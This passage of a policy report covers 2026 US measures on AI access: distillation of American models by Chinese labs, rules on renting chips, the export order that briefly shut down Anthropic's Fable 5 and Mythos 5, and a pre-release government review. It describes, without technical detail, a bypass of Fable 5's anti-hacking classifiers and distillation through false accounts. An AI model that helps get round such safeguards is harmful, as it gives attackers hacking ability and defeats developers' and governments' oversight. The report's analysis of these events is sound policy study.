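The false accounts broke Anthropic's terms, but it is less clear that the distillation was theft. Fortune (2026) discussed where distillation stops being normal industry practice. American copyright protects only works with a human author, so a company would struggle to claim ownership of its model's answers and has to rely mainly on its contracts. Suing a Chinese laboratory for breach of contract is slow, and a judgment would be hard to enforce in China.

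The US government's response has been uneven. Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (June 2026) that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply, but that the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to Stan's *White House* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

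The companies' own safeguards seem to have had more effect. A provider can look for accounts that collect answers systematically, check customers' identities and show less of a model's reasoning. Z.AI, as Zhipu now calls itself, planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by 26 November. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If that is right, Z.AI had relied on American models' answers enough for the safeguards to help delay the release. A determined laboratory can still open more accounts, buy through intermediaries or distil the models of a provider with weaker checks.

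### Renting chips

American companies' chips supplied 96% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May confirming that a Chinese company's subsidiaries need licences for advanced chips wherever they are. But those rules covered owning chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese laboratory could legally train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

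On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (CM Trade Law, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would let BIS require a licence when a foreigner uses a controlled item over a network, if the Commerce Secretary finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It covers any item under American export jurisdiction, so it could apply to some hosted software as well as to chips. The Senate had not passed the bill when BIS acted under its existing powers.

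The BIS rule took effect on 19 November. Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance. This score multiplies the trillions of calculations a chip does each second by the number of bits in each value it handles. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit values and so scores about 15,800. The limit is therefore about

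12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40% of peak speed, a plausible rate for training, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to do 10^26 calculations. Jared Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models shows that a company can reach the frontier with less computation, but 760 chips are still far fewer than a leading laboratory uses. They could run a coding agent for many people or train a small model.

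The rule also covers some ways around the limit. BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network, and the requirement applies if a centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Centres that already supplied Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States.

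Chinese companies now have to evade the rules by concealment. They can rent chips through an intermediary that hides the real customer, and smugglers can bring chips into China. The *New York Times* reported that a firm called Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on Alibaba's behalf. Data centres that the rules don't cover could also fill part of the gap with Chinese chips.

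Congress may write stricter limits into law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate's banking committee, backed adding chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the package includes limits on remote access and an 18-month ban on selling China chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which are one generation ahead of those Washington allows case by case. At a Senate hearing, also on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

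### How far China trails

Nobody has published a reliable estimate, in months, of how far Chinese models lag on coding alone. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that, on its index of many benchmarks, Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Coding may be one of China's weaker areas. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more of them.

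By July 2026 Woodward and Rogoyski thought the gap in hacking was still large but narrowing. In November Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. On these figures the gap has narrowed and widened several times, with no clear long-term trend.

A lag of a given length matters more when progress is faster. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a rival seven months behind November's 27-hour time horizon would have a horizon of about seven hours, and one nine months behind would have just under five. Both would have coding agents that were respectable by the standards of early 2026.

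Limits on chips should lengthen the lag. Moonshot usually brings out a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects this interval to reach twelve months or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. If a laboratory trails by L months on the day it releases a model, and releases one every R months, its lag grows to L + R just before the next release, so that

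average lag = L + R ÷ 2

If L is four months, the smallest gap Epoch AI found, the average lag is seven months when releases come every six months and ten months when they come every twelve. The longer interval would raise the total loss from being denied American models, G × m, by about 43% if the monthly loss stayed the same.

The true effect could be larger or smaller. A laboratory with less computing power would probably be further behind on release day. But several Chinese laboratories publish their weights, so a Chinese programmer waiting for Moonshot can switch to another company's newer model. The twelve-month figure is a forecast that unnamed people made a week after the rule began, and it applies to a complete loss of access, which may never happen.

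There are some early signs of disruption. Z.AI had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but one source told Reuters that the chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Asian data centres began approaching potential American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. The fall is consistent with a drop in Chinese demand but could have other causes.

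### China's replies

Beijing has responded more forcefully to the chip limits than to the model bans. When Congress moved in July to put three export-control measures into the defence bill, the Chinese government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In October it proposed its own export controls on AI technologies.

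Chinese companies have mostly responded to the limits by releasing products. Z.AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about its delayed flagship, but on 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, Z.AI has made up for some of its shortage of computing power with better methods. American Action Forum notes that Western export controls delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology during the Cold War but did not prevent it, and expects the limits on China to have the same effect.

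The bans also gave those companies customers. Before the 2024 block took effect, Alibaba and Zhipu began recruiting developers who used OpenAI's models, and every programmer who switches helps fund the next Chinese model instead of an American one. OpenAI and Anthropic lost sales to the firms they most wanted to hold back, which adds to C, the cost of hoarding.

### Keeping an advantage or containing a danger

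Officials and companies have given both kinds of reason for these measures, often in the same statement.

| Measure | Reasons about a rival's progress | Reasons about harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's block, 2024 | None given | None given |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, 2025 | Chinese firms could distil Claude and compete with American and allied companies | Chinese law can force firms to share data or help spies; their products could serve the armed forces |
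| Anthropic's distillation charge, 2026 | Rivals gain capabilities faster and more cheaply | Copies lack the original's safeguards |
| House debate on remote access, 2026 | China gains an advantage over American firms | Surveillance, weapons of mass destruction, automated cyber attacks |
| BIS rule, 2026 | None in the announcement | Unspecified threats to national security |

Anthropic's statement is the frankest, warning that Chinese firms could use its models to "advance their own AI development". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) summarised the aim as stopping an American adversary from advancing in AI. That is hoarding by this report's definition, though Anthropic would answer that an authoritarian state with frontier AI is itself a danger. The risk that Chinese law could compel firms to share data is a better example of a danger,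 since it would worry a customer in any country. The military reason is more one-sided. Anthropic had signed a contract with the US Defense Department that July, so its objection was to which armed forces would benefit rather than to military use.

In the House debate (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), Representative Bill Huizenga argued for ensuring that "Silicon Valley, not Xinjiang, remains the center of the AI revolution". Representative Michael Baumgartner warned of spyware, weapons and systems that escape human oversight. The bill mentions only risks to national security and foreign policy. BIS (2026) likewise presented its rule as closing a gap in existing controls and named no particular harm.

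Judging by its design rather than its announcement, the BIS rule targets China's ability to build frontier models, for whatever purpose. Its limit of about 760 H100s does little against hacking, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that running a capable model through much of a simulated attack cost only about £65. The limit does stop Chinese companies from renting enough computing in one place to train a frontier model. The rule also exempts commercial recommenders, the systems that choose which products or videos to show people. A government trying to hurt Chinese business in general would have had no reason to exempt them.

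Both companies ban customers based on location or ownership, regardless of conduct, so they exclude a Chinese-owned hospital with excellent security but not a careless American start-up. This would be reasonable if Chinese law made every Chinese owner a risk, as Anthropic argues, but a company trying to protect a national lead would adopt the same policy.

Washington has been less consistent than it would be if it only wanted to contain a danger or keep its lead. It delayed blacklisting DeepSeek for diplomatic reasons and still allowed Nvidia to sell some chips to China case by case. The November rule also removed a control on model weights that the Biden administration had introduced and the Trump administration never enforced. These concessions suggest that the government also treats the restrictions as something to trade in its wider negotiations with Beijing.

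## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export law to bar foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had previously used export law mostly to limit China's access to chips. Customers everywhere, including Americans, lost access to both models. Officials said the models were dangerous because they could help hackers.

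| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected organisations |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from both, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
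| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The June and July dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some secondary accounts, including two law firms' briefings, get details wrong. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) puts the letter of 26 June one week after the order instead of two, and HSF Kramer (2026) calls the April model Mythos 5.

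### Project Glasswing and the June release

Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in software, including code that experts had examined for decades, and link several into a working attack. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them.

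Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the programme began with 12 American technology and financial firms and soon took in about 40 more US software companies. Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, one of them a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China.

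Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request, and quickly, according to a source close to Anthropic. Press accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. Officials had already threatened export controls over the matter, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

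Relations between Anthropic and the government were also poor because, earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. In Fable 5, Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still reach nothing dangerous. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US and British governments, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of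 hours trying to break the safeguards.

### How a ban on foreigners became a shutdown

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a way to bypass some of those safeguards. On 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about something else, then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

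The next day officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. the models were offline.

In the letter, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic could estimate where a user was connecting from but not the user's nationality, so it could not tell an Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle from an American colleague at the next desk. The order took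 effect at once and Lutnick threatened criminal penalties, so Anthropic had no time to check its users and switched off the models for all of them.

According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to come down, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Export law gave Lutnick no direct way to take a product away from American customers, but a nationality rule that Anthropic could not apply had the same effect.

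Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data. If it can identify users by nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners while Americans kept access. A government that wanted to hoard a model would find a selective cutoff much more useful than a general shutdown.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, privately tell a company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. BIS has used such letters to stop sales of Nvidia chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that this letter had gone through no interagency review and had not needed any, S&P Global (2026) reported.

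Lutnick cited two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used this power. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to every foreigner in every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked the department for its evidence that the models might reach these services.

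Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country of most recent citizenship or permanent residence. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled file in San Francisco, the law treats the file as exported to Canada.

It is much less clear that using a model over the internet is an export at all. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5 users send requests and get answers, but never see the weights or the source code. BIS had also long held that using software on a remote server is not an export, and supporters of the Remote Access Security Act would have had little need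 for the bill if BIS already had power over remote use.

The government could reply that access is a slow form of release, because customers can distil a model from its answers. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that computers run. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though people can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a law professor's analysis (Rozenshtein, 2026), considers export controls on models' answers. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might be an export. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* made this argument before the order. It describes tests in which models from four leading American developers each produced information that probably falls under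 arms-export rules, in at least one category of weapon or military equipment.

That argument justifies blocking particular answers. To justify a ban on the whole model, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Rozenshtein nevertheless finds the legal framework plausible. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

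The US government had previously tried to control only the weights of AI models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also capped chip exports by country, required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. In May 2025 BIS said the rule stifled American innovation and announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. The control on weights stayed in the regulations until the chip rule of November 2026 removed it.

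Even if BIS had enforced it, the control would not have reached ordinary users of Fable 5, because the weights never leave the provider's machines. It would have affected foreign employees who handle the weights. It also would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, which according to Kaplan fell below the threshold.

### What the bypass proved

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, gave the government's account on 13 June. He said that a company both sides trusted had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the hacking ability of Mythos 5, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The Tom's Hardware article *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports Sacks's claim that the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once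 Anthropic had fixed the problem. Kessler later told the House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call.

The government's case is strongest on the underlying model's abilities. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, and only its safeguards kept the public from using that ability. An official who was told of a hole in them had good reason to worry.

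Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The company found in tests that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Nobody had found a universal bypass, one that opens up a wide range of harmful uses. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no company could release a new model, because nobody knows how to make safeguards perfect.

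Anthropic also said that the government had approved the release. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable 5 and cleared it days before the launch. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue, but the administration's side remembered its first response as a flat refusal.

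Outside experts agreed with Anthropic's test results, in which the company had an obvious interest. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. It had over 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June and nearly 150 by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories, who included executives at Nvidia and Adobe, argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that the order would hurt defenders more than attackers.

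In Hendrix's (2026) interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos agreed that Mythos 5 is probably the best model for finding flaws. He said its special value is that it can search a huge program for hours and then write complete attacks, which Amazon did not claim to have made Fable 5 do. He added that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would do what Amazon got Fable 5 to do, without needing a bypass. Stamos also thinks Anthropic helped cause the panic by presenting Mythos as far beyond every other model.

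Anthropic measured how much this bypass had helped an attacker, while officials worried about how much the next one might help. The comparison with Kimi K2.7 is good evidence that this bypass did little harm, but it doesn't show how much harm a better one could do. The government's underlying worry was reasonable, because in the British and American tests that July, the strongest closed models with their safeguards off were still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. But the worry applied equally on 9 June, when officials let the release go ahead.

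### What the shutdown cost

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies depended on it. Customers also kept access to Anthropic's other models, so most programmers lost only the advantage of Fable 5 over Opus 4.8. That advantage was probably smaller than the 1.8-fold speed-up that METR's pilot found over the older Opus 4.6. Stamos thought that withdrawing Opus 4.8 in the same way would have caused failures around the world, because most companies have no tested backup.

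The order still seriously harmed some users. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software for lawyers and relies on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington and called the harm "existential", as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. Legion asked the court to strike down the order, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers and that an AI model's answers are informational material, which American sanctions law protects. The department withdrew the controls a week later.

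The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Rozenshtein pointed out that it might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and concludes that such a ban locks out most of the engineers. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the ban did not cover. Locking out a smaller share would still be a serious loss to a company that uses its own models to build the next ones.

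Defenders in the Glasswing programme lost access to Mythos 5, and Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them. Foreign competitors advertised their independence from Washington. China's Z.AI promoted its new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, as free of borders, and Japan's Sakana AI offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the rise of Chinese open-weight models to about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models. That rise began in late 2024, so the June order can't have started it, though it may have added to it.

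The order also conflicted with the administration's own trade policy. In July 2025, Trump had set up a programme to sell packages of American chips, tools and models to allies, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

The order denied China very little, because Anthropic already banned Chinese customers. The shutdown did stop Chinese users with false identities, who could also have evaded a nationality check. But most of the people it cut off were Americans and citizens of friendly countries, so it was an inefficient way to hold back a rival.

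### The commitments that ended it

Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington within two days. The company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, according to a US official, but testers at the NSA and at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked for more fixes. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at over 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 had the stronger safeguards but stayed off until July because the public could use it, whereas only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.

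When Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, he cited Anthropic's undertakings to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It also promised to share news of serious bypasses quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

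Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a bypass is. It would measure how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how easily it can become a real attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. Such a scale would have given the two sides specific criteria to debate in June, but the companies drafting it have an interest in low scores.

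The settlement inconvenienced programmers. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 instead, and the user gets a notice. Harmless and harmful requests are hard to separate because a model that writes good code must be able to find flaws in it, and attackers want the same skill. Anthropic did not say how often the classifier blocks harmless requests, but said it would reduce these errors over time.

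Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old ones, the reason for keeping Fable 5 from the public for nearly three weeks is less clear. But a US official said that CAISI had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate, and neither side has published the test results that would settle the matter.

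### Danger, hoarding or a quarrel

Officials spoke of hacking, and Lutnick wrote of the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models. No official reason on record concerns productivity or the models' value for writing software. A Commerce spokesman cited American leadership as a reason for restoring access, telling Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security".

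Others saw the order as an attempt to keep an American advantage. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat it as part of a policy of reserving the best models for Americans. A Bloomberg analysis carried by Insurance Journal likewise described a government trying to keep technology for domestic use. It cited a letter that Senator Jim Banks had sent to officials that month, in which he warned of models that could automate much AI research and asked how to protect weights from theft. His warning is close to the argument about compounding gains, but Banks was outside the administration, and cutting off customers' access did nothing to protect the weights. A government reserving a coding tool for national use would also want its citizens to keep using it, but Lutnick wanted the models offline for everyone.

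The exemptions of 26 June are more ambiguous. They went to American organisations, while foreign members of Glasswing, including some the administration had approved that spring, had to wait. A rule based purely on safety would have readmitted a well-protected foreign bank or power company. But the listed organisations' foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again, so individual nationality was not the main concern. American agencies, including the Pentagon, kept using Anthropic's most advanced models during the shutdown, according to officials and company executives.

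The government did not restrict comparable models such as GPT-5.5, which could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do. An administration official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. The government soon applied this position to a competitor when, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at its request to a small group of trusted partners before the public. The position is consistent if the danger lies in the underlying model, but it does not explain why officials approved Fable 5 and then withdrew it over a bypass that gave users only what they could get from GPT-5.5.

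Bad relations between Anthropic and the administration partly explain the order. One official told Axios, "They screwed us." A source familiar with the administration's thinking said a change of attitude might be enough if Anthropic could not perfect its safeguards. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth used the order to justify having thrown Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute, and a White House official blamed Anthropic's poor communication in both cases. Stamos thought officials had either panicked over something they did not fully understand or taken the chance to punish a company that was out of favour.

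The evidence better fits a real fear of hacking, acted on in haste and made worse by the quarrel, than it fits hoarding. But officials could use the same power for other purposes. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary review of new models that Trump set up by executive order ten days before the shutdown.

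## Executive Order 14409 and the trusted-partner list

The voluntary review that Kessler mentioned comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order deals with access inside the United States. It allows the government to examine a strong new model before the developer's customers get access, and then help choose the "trusted partners", the organisations that may use the model before the public.

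### What the order sets up

Trump had rejected a tougher draft. The Next Web reported that it would have imposed a mandatory 90-day review before release, and that Trump scrapped a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns that the draft could weaken America's advantage in AI.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is the final text of the order. It covers models based only on their hacking ability, so skill at writing software does not count in itself. Security agencies must build a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

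A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and work with the agencies to select those partners. The order does not limit how long the partners can then have the model before the public does. If the government used its full 30 days and the partners had two weeks, the public would wait 44 days. Tom's Hardware described the 30 days as coming before any wider release, which is easy to misread as before public release.

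The order also directs the Treasury and the security agencies to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. When many companies search the same program with the same model, they tend to find the same flaws and overwhelm the program's few maintainers with duplicate reports. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the searching, check that the flaws are real and decide which to fix first. Agencies must also help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

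The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing one. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without citing a statute or getting a new one from Congress. But that statement in the order applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves departments' powers under other laws. Lutnick used one of those powers on 12 June to require an export licence for Fable 5. A company deciding whether to volunteer therefore had to consider what had just happened to Anthropic as well as the order's wording.

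The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that early review could catch dangerous abilities sooner, but that major developers could decline to take part and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run the clearinghouse in 2027, and that collecting sensitive details of models and flaws in federal systems could attract hackers.

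### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government first used this approach in late June, five weeks before the framework was due. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that agreeing was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible.

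On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies that the government had approved (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Altman wrote in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's list for Mythos Preview that spring had named 111 organisations.

OpenAI complied, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* it said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, defenders and partners abroad.

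According to the same announcement, Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, roughly matched Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks from start to finish, but warned that its tests could not capture every way people might use the model.

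OpenAI also held back Terra, a cheaper model that it described as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. If Terra was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, keeping it from the public did little for safety. Terra's hacking scores improved strongly when OpenAI let it reason for longer, which may have justified the restriction, but neither the company nor the government has explained the decision.

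Testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the models while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said on 7 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the models. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July (Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*), after a 13-day preview.

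It is unclear how voluntary OpenAI's limited preview was. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of the same treatment cannot be the whole explanation. But Altman told staff that a limited preview was not the company's preferred approach, and by then OpenAI had seen what could happen to a company that resisted. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, treats the June export order as an implicit threat to every later release.

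### Choosing partners under unpublished rules

Before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own early-access programmes for defenders, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. On 17 July CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House was taking over the choice of partners. That week the administration launched its clearinghouse, Gold Eagle. According to one of CNBC's sources, the White House would use it to decide which companies could have new models, a much larger job than coordinating repairs. A White House official again said that the companies decide. CNBC relied on anonymous sources, but their account matches how OpenAI's preview had worked three weeks earlier.

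"Nobody knows what the requirements are" for a company to qualify, according to *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary that the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation published on the day of OpenAI's preview. It added that the administration did not seem to know either. In early July officials were negotiating with companies over tests, timelines and who should get access, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

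The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials met leading technology companies on 4 August, and some details came out. The plan would exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Smaller companies and open-source developers were mostly absent from these conversations, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Lawmakers meanwhile attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

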